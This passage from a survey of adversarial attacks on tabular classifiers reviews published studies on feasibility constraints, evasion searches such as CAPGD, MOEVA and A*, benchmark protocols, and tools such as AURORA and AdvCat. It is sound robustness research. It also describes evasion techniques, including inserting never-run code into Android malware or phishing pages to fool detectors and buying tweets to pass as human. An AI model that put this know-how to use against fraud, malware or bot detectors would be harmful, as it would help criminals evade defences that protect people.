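| Adult income | before repair | 87.5 | 20.8 | 20.4 |
| | after repair | 65.2 | 61.7 | 32.4 |

The best competing attacks achieved both aims on 43.5% of the phishing records, 14.1% of the bank records and 25.4% of the income records. CaFA is clearly better at satisfying this set of rules, but whether its records could exist depends on how good the rules are.

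### False rules and missing rules

Ben-Tov and colleagues checked the mined rules on 1,500 genuine bank records that had not been used in the mining. They first counted how many of these records satisfied every mined rule. They then changed a feature in each record to a random value forbidden by one of the handwritten rules, and counted how often the mined rules detected the change.

| Mined rules | Number of rules | Genuine records accepted | Broken records caught |
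|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's method | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, set used in the attacks | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Valiant's method, from an earlier paper on learning theory, keeps only rules that every training record satisfies.

The set of 5,000 mined rules used in the attacks rejects nearly 12% of unaltered records and catches only 75.1% of the invalid ones. Each rule has few exceptions, but a record counts as invalid if it violates any one of them. The 75.1% may overstate how well the rules would catch an attack, because the test uses random forbidden values, which are often far from the original, while an attack tends to make smaller changes that are harder to catch. The test also treats the handwritten rules as correct, so the mined rules are scored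 as right when they wrongly reject administrators with university degrees.

A robustness test makes a classifier look safer than it is if a false rule forbids records that an attacker could have used, and weaker than it is if a missing rule allows impossible records. Against the same classifier on the bank data, CaFA succeeded on about 78% of records under a weak set of rules and about 30% under a stricter set close to the one used in the main tests. The 30% figure is a fair measure of the classifier's vulnerability only if most of the extra records that the stricter rules reject are impossible.

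Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to carry out the attacks on 11 real phishing pages, editing the addresses and code by hand. They produced working pages that evaded the detector in up to about 55% of cases. For one page, the attack required an address one character longer with one fewer digit, and code that sends information by email. They put the code in a part of the page that never runs, and the page looked the same.

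The mined rules didn't improve the results in this test. The version of CaFA that only limited the number of changed features did as well. The mined rules had missed subtle relationships between the percentages of different kinds of hyperlink, so a repaired record could satisfy the rules and still describe a page that can't exist. The test covered only 11 pages, so it isn't strong evidence against mined rules in general.

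### From a feature vector to a working program

 

The phishing pages had to be built by hand because many different pages can produce the same feature vector, and some vectors match no page at all. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, by Pierazzi and colleagues, sets four conditions for an attack on the real object:

- The attacker has a way to make each change, such as adding code to a program without having its source.
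- The object still does what the attacker needs, so malware still runs and still does harm.
- The object looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The changes survive any cleaning that takes place before the model reads the features.

The phishing page with unused email code could fail the last condition. The evasion might no longer work if the detector removed unused code before computing the features.

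Changes to a real object also tend to alter features that the attacker didn't mean to touch. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If $\delta$ is the change the attacker wants and $\eta$ is the side effect, the model reads

$$x'=x+\delta+\eta$$

Suppose a malware author wants to add a function call that lowers a detector's score by 3 points. The author copies it from a harmless app, but the code around it brings in two other features that raise the score by 1 point each. The score falls by only 1 point overall, so a different piece of code with a weaker main effect might be a better choice.

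Pierazzi and colleagues apply this approach to Android malware. Their attack takes code from harmless apps and inserts it into malicious ones, behind conditions that are never true but are hard for an analysis program to resolve. The inserted code never runs, so the malware behaves as before, but the detector finds the new features. Using a collection of about 170,000 apps, they evaded the detector DREBIN and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes on average to produce each app. An extended version of the paper examines adversarial training as a defence.

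A vector that evades detection doesn't prove that a real attack exists, because there may be no program that produces it. But if a set includes every vector that real programs can produce, and none of the vectors in it evades detection, then no real program can either.

### Fields computed from other fields

For fraud detection, *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the raw fields of a card transaction from the features that a company computes from them. A fraudster can choose the card, the amount and the time, but can't directly edit a feature such as the number of transactions on that card in the last 24 hours.

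An attack that changes this count from 5 to 12 leaves open how the fraudster would do it. Other transactions would have to move into the 24-hour window, which would also change the features of every group they belong to. Melo and colleagues therefore let the attack change only raw fields and then update the computed features:

- If the fraudster switches to a different stolen card, the count for the card goes back to 1. The attack copies all the card's fields from another real card, because details such as the verification result vary between issuers.
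- If the total spent on a card in the last hour is 1,200 and the fraudster lowers the current amount from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150.
- If the fraudster waits before paying, the time window contains different transactions, and every count and total based on it may change.

The third kind of update is too slow to calculate exactly during training, so the method estimates it. For groups with many transactions, such as all purchases from a large shop, it looks up the average value at the new time. For small groups, it uses a regression model that predicts the new values from the original transaction and the length of the delay. These estimates keep the computed features roughly consistent with the raw ones, but some may not match any possible history of transactions.

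Melo and colleagues report that training on such attacks prevents performance losses of about 30% under moderate attacks, but lowers performance by 4% to 7% when there is no attack. They also show why a list of changeable features can be too simple, since a fraudster can't set the 24-hour count at will, but the count isn't fixed either.

### A graph of allowed changes

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) represents the attacker's options as a graph. Each node is a record, and each arrow is a change the attacker can make to turn one record into another, with a cost attached. The feasible set is every record the attacker can reach from the original. Because arrows have a direction, the graph can allow an attacker to buy more tweets for an account but not delete any.

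The lowest-cost attack is then the lowest-cost path to a record that evades the model. A* search, a standard method for finding such paths, next examines the record with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, the first evading record the search selects is the one with the lowest cost.

The fraudster has to remove 3 points from the fraud detector's score and can't change the account type or get a corporate address. No available edit removes more than 2 points, so dividing the remaining points by 2 never overestimates the number of edits still needed.

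| Record | Edits so far | Points still to lose | Estimated further edits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Real phone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Free email | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Country B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Real phone and free email | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

After the original record, the search examines the record with the real phone and finds that adding a free address to it evades the detector. No other record has a sum below 2, so there can't be a cheaper attack. A search without estimates would have to examine all three single edits before finding this attack.

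For a linear model, Kulynych and colleagues compute the estimate from the distance to the decision boundary in continuous space. This estimate is never too high, because an attacker who can move freely through that space never needs a longer route than one who has to follow the arrows. For other models, estimates are either slow to compute or approximate, and an approximate one may lose the guarantee.

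Their main test uses a Twitter-bot detector with 88% accuracy. They divide each numerical feature into 20 ranges and treat the ranges as categories, so each arrow represents moving one feature up or down by one range. For the 41 accounts that the detector identified as bots, the fewest changes needed to evade detection averaged 2.2. Getting the detector to classify the accounts as human with at least 75% confidence took an average of 3.9 changes. A* examined up to 32 times fewer records than a search without estimates.

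They also compared these costs with the usual measure of robustness, which lets the attacker move anywhere in continuous space. The true cost was up to 26 times higher in the basic attack, so ignoring the constraints can make a classifier look much less robust than it is.

This first graph overstates what an attacker can do, because it allows every feature to change in either direction, so an account could even become younger. A second graph includes only what online services sell: tweets and replies at about 2 dollars each, and likes and retweets at about 2.5 cents each. Some combination of these purchases was enough for 70% of the bots to evade detection, at an average cost of 35.70 dollars. With the 75% confidence requirement, evasion was possible for only 19%.

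These guarantees depend on how accurately the graph represents the changes an attacker can make. Kulynych and colleagues left out three features, including the ratio of favourites to tweets, because they couldn't recalculate them without the original tweets. But they kept the average number of likes per tweet, which falls when an account buys tweets that nobody likes. The graph treats adding tweets and changing this average as separate changes, so some of its paths may lead to accounts that no set of purchases would produce.

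### How often published attacks check these conditions

Dyrmishi and colleagues recorded which conditions each of their 53 studies takes into account. They collected the papers up to March 2025.

| Condition | Studies that consider it |
|---|---|
| The attack fools the model | 53 |
| At least some feasibility constraints | 44 |
| Legal values and formats | 38 |
| Which features the attacker can change | 33 |
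| Rules linking features | 28 |
| All three kinds of feasibility constraint | 13 |
| Plausibility | 11 |
| Preserved meaning | 6 |

Of the 44 studies that consider feasibility, only 13 cover legal values, changeable features and rules that link features together. Some of the lower counts also include studies with only basic checks. For example, two of the 11 studies on plausibility do little more than round whole-number features and keep values between a minimum and a maximum.

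The figure for preserved meaning needs more careful reading because the review excludes attacks that change an object before its features are computed, and these are the attacks most likely to include a check that malware still runs. The review also defines preserved meaning as keeping the correct label. Kireev and colleagues reject that requirement for tabular data, because an attack is a threat whenever the attacker reaches their goal with a feasible record. For malware, the two criteria usually give the same result, since a program that no longer does harm is no longer malware and is no longer useful to the attacker.

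### Attempts to measure coherence

A defender without a full list of rules can instead check whether a changed record resembles genuine ones. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) proposes one method for keeping records coherent during an attack and two ways to measure the result.

The method deals with features that depend on others in ways the attacker can't calculate. In the intensive-care data, for example, the codes for a patient's diagnosis and affected body system come from a clinical scoring system, and the table lacks some of that system's inputs. For each such feature, a regression model trained on genuine records predicts its value from the other features. Whenever the attack changes a record, the model supplies a new value.

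This suits a quantity such as body mass index better than a category. Itzhakev and colleagues number the categories, so a regression model may predict a meaningless value halfway between two body systems. A classifier that chooses among the existing codes would avoid this. The method also requires knowing which features depend on others, and it can't handle circular dependencies.

Their first measure is the share of attacked records that an anomaly detector flags. They train a separate detector on the genuine records of each class and apply the one for the class that the model predicts. A single detector trained on all transactions might not flag a disguised fraudulent transaction, because it resembles other frauds. When the model classifies that transaction as legitimate, their method compares it only with legitimate ones.

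One of the two detectors is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it. It flags a record if the reconstruction error is more than two standard deviations above the average for the record's class. The other, an isolation forest, splits the data at random and flags records that are easy to separate from the rest.

The second measure uses SHAP values. It flags a record if any feature's contribution to the prediction falls outside the range seen in genuine training records of the predicted class.

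With many features, this test can easily raise false alarms. The Twitter dataset in the study has 115 features and only 544 hateful users, the smaller of its two classes. If all 544 were in the training data and no two contributions were equal, a new genuine record would have a 2 in 545 chance of falling outside the range for any one feature. Across 115 features, a genuine record would fall outside the range for 0.42 features on average. The real figure may be quite different, because preprocessing removes some features and tree models often produce equal values. But a detection rate for attacked records means little without the rate at which the test flags genuine ones.

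Both measures test whether a record is typical, not whether it is possible. A rare but genuine patient record may look anomalous. A new account with a corporate address may look ordinary if each value is common. The measures help estimate the risk of detection, but they can't replace validity constraints.

### What "imperceptible" means when software reads the record

In image research, a change is imperceptible if a person can't see the difference between the original and altered pictures. Much of the work on tables has kept the mathematics of this idea. In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 34 of the 53 studies use a distance between the original and changed records as an attack objective. The review also lists 12 studies that report such distances without discussing what they mean for plausibility.

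Imperceptibility doesn't transfer well to categorical data, because perceiving a difference requires seeing both versions of a record. A fraudster submits only the disguised transaction, so neither the software nor a human reviewer has an original to compare it with. They can notice an illegal value, a broken rule or an unusual combination, but a single changed field can cause all three problems, while a record with six changed fields may have none of them.

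Kulynych and colleagues describe a case in which no person inspects the data. Some classifiers read encrypted network traffic to infer whether someone is visiting a website on a watch list. The user can evade them by adding dummy packets, which the browser and server ignore. In the test, the attack evaded the classifier on all 577 recordings, adding an average of 12 packets to recordings that averaged 1,750. Extra packets use bandwidth and cause delays, so it helps to add few of them even though no person would notice more.

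Phishing is different because it has a human observer, the victim, who must find the page convincing. The victim sees the page, while the detector uses features of its address and code. A large change in those features can be invisible on the screen, and changing one word on the screen may leave the features unchanged. For this reason, the review notes, Gressel and colleagues argue that researchers should judge plausibility on the original object, which here is the page.

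Software can measure the size of a change if it has kept an earlier version of the record. A hospital system may hold a patient's previous diagnosis codes, and a bank may know which device a customer normally uses. A platform can also log failed attempts, so a fraudster who resubmits a transaction with only the email address changed leaves two nearly identical records to compare. A smaller edit may then be easier to detect, because the two attempts are more obviously linked.

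## How enforcing constraints changes measured robustness

A tester who has written down the validity constraints and the mutability mask still has to make the attack obey them. There are four common ways to do this:

- Post-hoc filtering runs the attack without constraints and discards the invalid results.
- A penalty in the loss makes a record less attractive to the attack when it breaks a rule.
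- In-attack projection repairs the record after each step.
- Masking blocks every change to a feature that the attacker can't alter.

How a tester enforces constraints can decide whether a classifier looks safe. In the fraud example, the fraudster can make two edits but can't change the account type or use a corporate address with a new account. Two of the records the fraudster can reach this way evade the detector. A tester might run an attack that searches for the lowest score and uses a projection to replace a forbidden corporate address with a free one.

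| Method | Record the attack returns | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | established account, real phone | 3 | discarded, so the tester counts no attack |
| Mask only | corporate address, real phone | 4 | breaks the rule about corporate addresses |
| Mask and a penalty of half a point | corporate address, real phone | 4 | breaks the same rule |
| Mask and a penalty of two points | free address, real phone | 5 | a real evasion |
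| Mask and projection | free address, real phone | 5 | a real evasion |

Filtering fails because the attack returns only its lowest-scoring record, so valid records with slightly higher scores never reach the filter. The small penalty fails because breaking the rule still lowers the attacker's score by half a point.

### Penalties and repairs in CAPGD

A gradient attack can use a rule only as a number that is 0 when the record satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation. Simonetto and colleagues list these conversions in their 2023 preprint:

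| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0, a-b)$ |
| $a = b$ | the absolute difference between $a$ and $b$ |
| $a$ is on a list | distance to the nearest value on the list |
| two rules both hold | sum of their penalties |
| at least one of two rules holds | the smaller penalty |

A loan application with 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total gets a penalty of 2. The rule about corporate addresses requires either a 0 in the "corporate" column or a 1 in the "established" column. A new account with a corporate address differs from each required value by 1, so its penalty is 1.

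Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers, repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and then moves the result back within the distance limit. CPGD is a version of PGD that subtracts the penalties from the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\ell(h(x),y)-\sum_i \text{penalty}(x,\omega_i)$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is its ordinary loss, and each $\omega_i$ is a rule. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, found that CPGD rarely produced a record that both fooled the model and satisfied the rules. They replaced it with CAPGD, which makes four changes:

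- The step size starts at twice the distance limit and halves when progress stalls.
- Each step keeps some of the direction of the previous one.
- The attack starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, which makes it less likely to get stuck among invalid records.
- After each step, a repair recalculates every feature that a rule defines by a formula.

The repair handles only rules that require a feature to equal a formula. For inequalities, such as the one about open accounts, CAPGD still depends on the penalty.

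The two papers give a rough idea of how much the repair step matters. In the 2023 preprint, CPGD included the repair and lowered the accuracy of the network RLN on loans from 68.1% to 1.9%. In the 2024 paper, CPGD left RLN's accuracy unchanged at 68.3%. The later paper's formula for CPGD still contains the repair, but its text describes the repair as new in CAPGD, and the results are consistent with CPGD having run without it. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the gap.

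Both papers count an invalid result as a failed attack, which amounts to filtering out invalid results after the attack. The 68.3% therefore reflects how badly CPGD handles the loan rules and is not evidence that RLN is robust.

### Adding an evolutionary search

MOEVA keeps a population of changed versions of one record, combines and mutates them, and favours those that do well on three separate measures: how little they break the rules, how low the model's confidence in the correct class is, and how close they are to the original. It needs only the model's scores, with no gradients or penalty weight. However, running 100 generations of 100 new versions each takes about 10,000 model evaluations per original record.

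CAA combines the two methods. It runs CAPGD first, then uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed. These are some of the 2024 results, as the percentage of records in the attacked class that the model still classified correctly:

| Dataset | Network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| | VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
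| | STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Web addresses | RLN | 94.4 | 92.8 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 10.8 |
| Botnet traffic | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Intensive care | TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |

On botnet traffic, TabNet appears almost perfectly robust under CAPGD and not at all robust under MOEVA, although both attacks had the same constraints and distance limit. That dataset has 360 constraints, and CAPGD found no valid evasions against any of the five networks. On the loan data, however, CAPGD did much better than MOEVA against VIME. Across all the experiments, each attack found valid evasions for hundreds of records where the other failed.

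CAA is also faster than MOEVA when CAPGD succeeds on most of the records. Attacking RLN on loans took 10 seconds with CAA and 50 with MOEVA. *TabularBench*, a public benchmark for neural networks on tabular data, uses CAA as its attack.

### Repairing records with a diffusion model

A formula can repair an instalment, but some rules link several features without determining which one should change. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to repair records that break such rules. The model learns to remove noise from data, so each step tends to make a damaged record look more like a genuine one.

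Their method, CARDIFF, alternates between a few PGD steps and a few denoising steps. It measures the total violation $\Phi(x)$ as the sum of the squared violations of six rules. After each denoising step, which produces a record $x'$, it moves the record in the direction that lowers the violation fastest:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x'-\gamma\,\frac{\nabla\Phi(x')}{\lVert\nabla\Phi(x')\rVert}$$

The step size $\gamma$ balances a lower violation against staying close to the diffusion model's estimate of a clean record. These are the results on the Lending Club loans:

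| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF fools the model more often than PGD and violates the constraints far less. But a record is valid only if its violation is exactly 0, and the average violation doesn't show how many records are valid. An average of 1.8 could mean that most records are valid and a few are badly wrong, or that every record is slightly wrong. CAPGD's violation is also surprisingly high for an attack with a built-in repair step.

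The method needs rules with usable gradients. Dogoulis and colleagues say it can't enforce discontinuous, combinatorial or rule-based constraints without smoothing or an extra repair step. That excludes many of the rules that matter for categorical data, including the one about corporate addresses.

### The same attack under four protocols

Zeng and colleagues designed *FraudBench* to isolate the effect of how a tester enforces constraints. They vary only the protocol and keep the data, model, attack budget and random seed the same. Protocol A counts every result of an unconstrained attack, and B filters the same results afterwards. C1 adds a projection after each attack step, and C2 adds both a projection and a mask.

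| Dataset | Records | Fraud or default | What the projection repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card transactions | 284,807 | 0.17% | nothing, as the features are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS, online transactions | 590,540 | 3.5% | one-hot columns |
| Lending Club, loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | the monthly instalment |
| Sparkov, simulated card purchases | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | one-hot columns |

The main experiments run CAPGD for ten steps against a small neural network, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 on the processed features. Numerical features are measured in standard deviations, so each can change by at most 0.1 standard deviations. The results are averages over three random seeds. Zeng and colleagues sample a tenth of each dataset and test on a fifth of that sample, so a CCFD test set contains only about 10 frauds.

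PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures the damage. A model that ranks every fraud above every legitimate record scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of frauds in the data. The second measure is the number of feasible successes, meaning valid records that change the model's prediction. Each table cell gives the PR-AUC followed by the number of feasible successes.

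| Dataset | No attack | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 / 0 | 0.598 / 0 | – | – |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 / 0 | 0.433 / 0 | 0.079 / 93.7 | 0.412 / 4.3 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 / 3.7 | 0.306 / 3.7 | 0.105 / 2,071.0 | 0.105 / 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 / 0 | 0.626 / 0 | 0.440 / 17.0 | 0.501 / 13.0 |

A tester who filtered the loan results would report about four successful attacks, while one who used a projection and a mask would report more than 2,800. Most of the gap comes from the formula that determines a loan's instalment. A loan of 10,000 dollars over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of 332.14 dollars. If the attack lowers the amount to 9,500 dollars, the instalment has to be 315.54 dollars. An attack that ignores the formula will almost never produce that figure, whereas the projection calculates it after every step.

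The sampling leaves about 26,800 loans in each test set, of which about 5,400 defaulted. The 2,832 successes are therefore about 11% of the loans if the attack covered all of them, or about 53% of the defaults if it covered only those.

### Why the mask helps on loans and hurts on card fraud

The mask raised the number of successes on loans, even though a mask only removes options. Any attack that works under C2 also counts under C1, so the search under C1 must have missed at least 760 valid attacks.

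Zeng and colleagues also report the share of changed predictions that came from valid records. Dividing the feasible successes by this share gives the total number of changed predictions. On loans, the total is about 2,829 for C1 (2,071.0 / 0.732) and 2,832 for C2, where every changed record was valid. The mask therefore added almost no changed predictions and mainly turned invalid results into valid ones, probably by freezing features such as the number of open accounts, which the instalment repair doesn't cover.

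On IEEE-CIS, the same calculation gives about 198 changed predictions under C1 and 4.3 under C2, so the mask prevented nearly all of the changes. Zeng and colleagues explain that the model relies mostly on features the attacker can't change. They call their mask conservative, so a tester who let the attacker change more features might get a higher count.

PR-AUC doesn't show these differences on the loan data because it is 0.105 under A, C1 and C2. With 20% defaults, the lowest possible value is about 0.11, though the exact minimum depends slightly on how the area is calculated. At that point, nearly every loan that defaulted ranks below every loan that didn't. All three attacks reduce PR-AUC to roughly its minimum, so it can't show which attack is stronger.

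### What filtering does to the ranking of models

Zeng and colleagues compare different kinds of model using Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's scores. They run it on the neural network, on the tree ensemble XGBoost, and on a combination that averages the predictions of these two and a logistic regression. Each cell gives the PR-AUC under A, then under B.

| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost | Combination |
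|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.651 / 0.651 | 0.774 / 0.774 | 0.728 / 0.728 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 / 0.432 | 0.037 / 0.548 | 0.063 / 0.516 |
| Lending Club | 0.121 / 0.305 | 0.179 / 0.360 | 0.139 / 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 / 0.625 | 0.109 / 0.678 | 0.074 / 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, the ranking reverses completely, with the neural network falling from first under A to last under B. On loans, XGBoost ranks first under A and the combination ranks first under B, though by only 0.007. On Sparkov, XGBoost stays first, but the other two models swap places.

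The ranking under B may have little to do with robustness. Zeng and colleagues describe B as keeping only the valid attacked records. CAPGD produced essentially no valid records on IEEE-CIS, so there should have been nothing left to score, but the table shows a PR-AUC of 0.433. That is exactly the model's score without an attack, and the same match appears on Sparkov. The program probably replaces each invalid attacked record with the original.

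If so, the ranking under B mostly reflects how well the models perform when nobody attacks them. A buyer who chose XGBoost for IEEE-CIS because of its 0.548 would get a good fraud detector but learn almost nothing about how it behaves under attack. A ranking under C1 or C2 would help, but *FraudBench* runs Square Attack only under A and B.

The choice of attack can affect measured robustness as much as the protocol does. On CCFD, XGBoost's PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJumpAttack, which uses only the predicted class. The gap may come from the distance limit, since HopSkipJumpAttack normally has no fixed limit and searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction.

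### Whether these attacks ever changed a category

The one-hot projection sets the largest column in each group to 1 and the others to 0. In the published equations, it comes after the step that keeps every column within 0.1 of its original value. With a limit that small, the projection always restores the original category.

If the code follows these equations, the projection prevented the attacks under C1 and C2 from changing any category on IEEE-CIS or Sparkov, so all their successes came from numerical features. But the code may scale the columns or apply the limit differently. Running the public code and counting the attacked records whose active category differs from the original would test this inference.

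The inference would also explain the Sparkov results, where the model's PR-AUC is 0.005 under A but 0.440 once the projection restores the categories. Most of the damage under A would then have come from impossible records, such as a purchase that belongs partly to several shop categories.

The 4.3 feasible successes on IEEE-CIS therefore can't show that the detector is hard to evade, because swaps of device type and email domain, which often worked in Kireev and colleagues' tests, change categories.

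For the loan dataset, the projection recalculates the instalment, and the only one-hot rule that Zeng and colleagues list concerns the length of the loan. But a borrower can also change the stated purpose. If the validity check ignores the purpose columns, some of the 2,832 successes may have a purpose that is 0.9 of one category and 0.1 of another.

### Defences under the constrained attacks

Zeng and colleagues test two defences for the neural network. One is adversarial training on records that CAPGD has modified. The other clips every numerical value to within three standard deviations of the average. These are the PR-AUC values under C2:

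| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Combination of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training gives the best result on all three. On CCFD, tested under A, adversarial training didn't help, and the combination of models did best with 0.794. Each test set has so few frauds that this ranking could easily change with other seeds.

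Clipping was unlikely to stop the attack, which moves each value by at most 0.1 standard deviations and so rarely pushes one past the limit of three. Clipping also alters genuine records with extreme values, which may be why the model did worse on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov.

On the loan data, the adversarially trained model did surprisingly well under attack, scoring 0.316, slightly more than the undefended model's 0.308 without an attack. The training may have improved the model in general, or CAPGD may be ineffective against it. Running MOEVA would help to settle this, but Zeng and colleagues leave a broader comparison with MOEVA and CAA to future work.

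The scores for the combination of models are also hard to interpret. CAPGD needs gradients, which the XGBoost part doesn't have, so the two sets of figures may come from different attacks.

Adversarial training may help even when the training records break the constraints. Simonetto and colleagues trained their networks on ordinary PGD attacks that ignored the constraints, then tested them with CAA. As in their 2023 tests, the training protected RLN on loans far better than it protected VIME. With STG, the training reduced accuracy on unattacked loan records from 66.4% to 15.6%.

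### AURORA and its plausibility threshold

A tester can also keep the invalid results and give them less weight. Silva and colleagues do this in AURORA, an open-source tool that runs several attacks and combines the results into a score from 0 (not robust) to 100 (very robust). The score is 100 minus the average of three percentages: how often a targeted attack reaches its target class, how often any attack changes the prediction, and how much accuracy falls relative to its original level.

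They tested it on CatBoost, a tree model, with 1,000 records of network traffic. The model used two numerical features and two categorical ones, the protocol and the state of the connection. These are the results for untargeted attacks:

| Attack | Median distance | Predictions changed | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 2.05 | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 147.22 | 81.8% | 0.12% |
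| HopSkipJumpAttack, repaired at the end | 4.0 | 42.9% | 42.9% |

A2PM, an attack that takes the structure of tables into account, was the most effective and took less than a fifth of a second for 1,000 records. HopSkipJumpAttack took more than three minutes with an added repair step, which makes the records valid after the search has finished. This repair often undoes the evasion. In the targeted test, HopSkipJumpAttack reached the target class every time without the repair and 48.3% of the time with it.

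AURORA gives the same model a worst-case score of 13 (not robust) under A2PM and the repaired attacks, but 73 (robust) under the unconstrained attacks. Silva and colleagues present the 73 as a warning that a tester who uses unsuitable attacks may wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

Even the average over the suitable attacks, 65, overstates robustness, partly because it includes the ZOO attack, which never changed a prediction. Without ZOO, the average would be about 53.

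The adjustment depends on a distance. For categorical features, it counts changed columns, so one substitution adds 2. For numerical features, it uses a scaled Euclidean distance. Results keep their full weight up to this threshold:

$$T=2C+\sum_{j}\left|\operatorname{median}(X_j)\right|$$

$C$ is the number of categorical features, and the sum is over the numerical ones. Beyond the threshold, the weight falls steadily to a tenth at a distance of $2T$ and then approaches 0. At a distance of 147, the weight is about 0.0014, which reduces 81.8% to 0.12%.

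The term $2C$ equals a record's distance when every categorical feature has changed. In the CatBoost test, it contributes 4 of the threshold's roughly 4.05. The repaired HopSkipJumpAttack has a median distance of 4.0, which suggests that it typically replaced both the protocol and the connection state, yet the attack kept its full weight. On a dataset with 50 categorical features, an attack could replace all 50 without losing any weight. The threshold therefore sets no edit budget for purely categorical data.

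The threshold can also let invalid records through. AURORA adds an extra penalty for broken one-hot features, but only when the distance exceeds the threshold. A record with two active connection states differs from the original in one column, so its distance is 1 and it avoids the penalty. AURORA also doesn't check rules that link features. A UDP packet can't belong to a connection that ended with a TCP reset, but a record that combines the two passes as long as each field has one active value. Silva and colleagues suggest adding such dependencies in future work.

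## The zero-day setting, where no domain rules exist yet

Filters, penalties and projections all need a list of constraints that someone has written or mined, and for a new threat that list may not exist. Bao and colleagues give this as a reason for building FEAT without domain rules, as do Orsini and colleagues for AdvCat, a service for testing other organisations' classifiers. Both groups conclude that defining rules for "zero-day attack events" is impossible, because analysts may not know about a threat when an attack arrives.

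### Three meanings of "zero-day"

In software security, a zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the vendor has had no days to fix. In work on classifiers, the term can mean that the defender lacks one of three things.

| What the defender lacks | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain rules for the threat | Nobody has worked out which log events a new kind of intruder can alter |
| Training examples of the threat | A malware detector has never seen a program from this family |
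| Experience of the attack algorithm | A model trained to resist PCAA faces FEAT |

A defender can lack one of these and still have the others. For example, a bank may know every rule about its transaction records but have no example of a new fraud scheme. If someone invents a better search algorithm for an old kind of fraud, the bank still has its rules and training data.

An intruder with a new method may still have studied the target system for months and may know what every log event means. AdvCat receives only coded records and scores because its clients want to protect their data and models, not because intruders are limited to the same information.

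### Which rules a new threat leaves unknown

The owner of a system can write many validity constraints before any attack takes place, because these constraints describe the records. The rule about corporate addresses, for example, applies equally to a fraud scheme that nobody has seen. The mutability mask is harder to write in advance, because the owner may not know what a new attacker can do.

Rules mined from past data are riskier here than for familiar threats. A new kind of intrusion may produce a genuine record unlike any in that data, and a mined rule could reject it as impossible. A new threat may also introduce a category that has no code yet, such as a log event from newly installed software.

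Bao et al. and Orsini et al. also argue, more convincingly, that analysts would have to investigate each type of incident separately because attack techniques and computer systems vary so much. A company that tests classifiers for many clients can't easily do that.

### How AdvCat tests a model without rules

AdvCat's test has four steps:

1. The client replaces every category with an integer, removes the names of the features and sends a set of test records.
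2. The client lets AdvCat query the model, which returns a predicted class and a confidence.
3. AdvCat searches for damaging edits with FSGS, SGS or bandit search, within an edit budget and a time limit.
4. AdvCat reports how far the model's accuracy and related measures changed, along with the average number of queries and the running time.

AdvCat doesn't train a surrogate, because that would require extra data and some idea of the model's architecture. Its attacks are untargeted. A client who knows which features an attacker can change may supply a list of them, but the test can run without it.

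The tester sees only integer codes, so they can't check whether a changed record could exist. Suppose the search finds that changing feature 7 from 12 to 431 evades the model. Only the client can look up what those codes mean. The report that Orsini and colleagues describe contains performance figures and costs, so a client who wants to check feasibility should also ask for the changed records.

Denial constraints on categorical features depend only on which values are the same. The codes still show this, so a program could mine the constraints from coded records. However, AdvCat receives only test records, and there may be too few to support reliable constraints.

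### Results on a detector that has never seen an intrusion

DeepLog, one of the models that Orsini and colleagues tested, is meant to work without examples of the threat. It is a neural network that learns to predict the next event in a log from the events before it, and it trains only on sessions without security incidents. Once trained, it raises an alarm if the next event isn't among its most likely predictions. The operator chooses how many predictions to accept.

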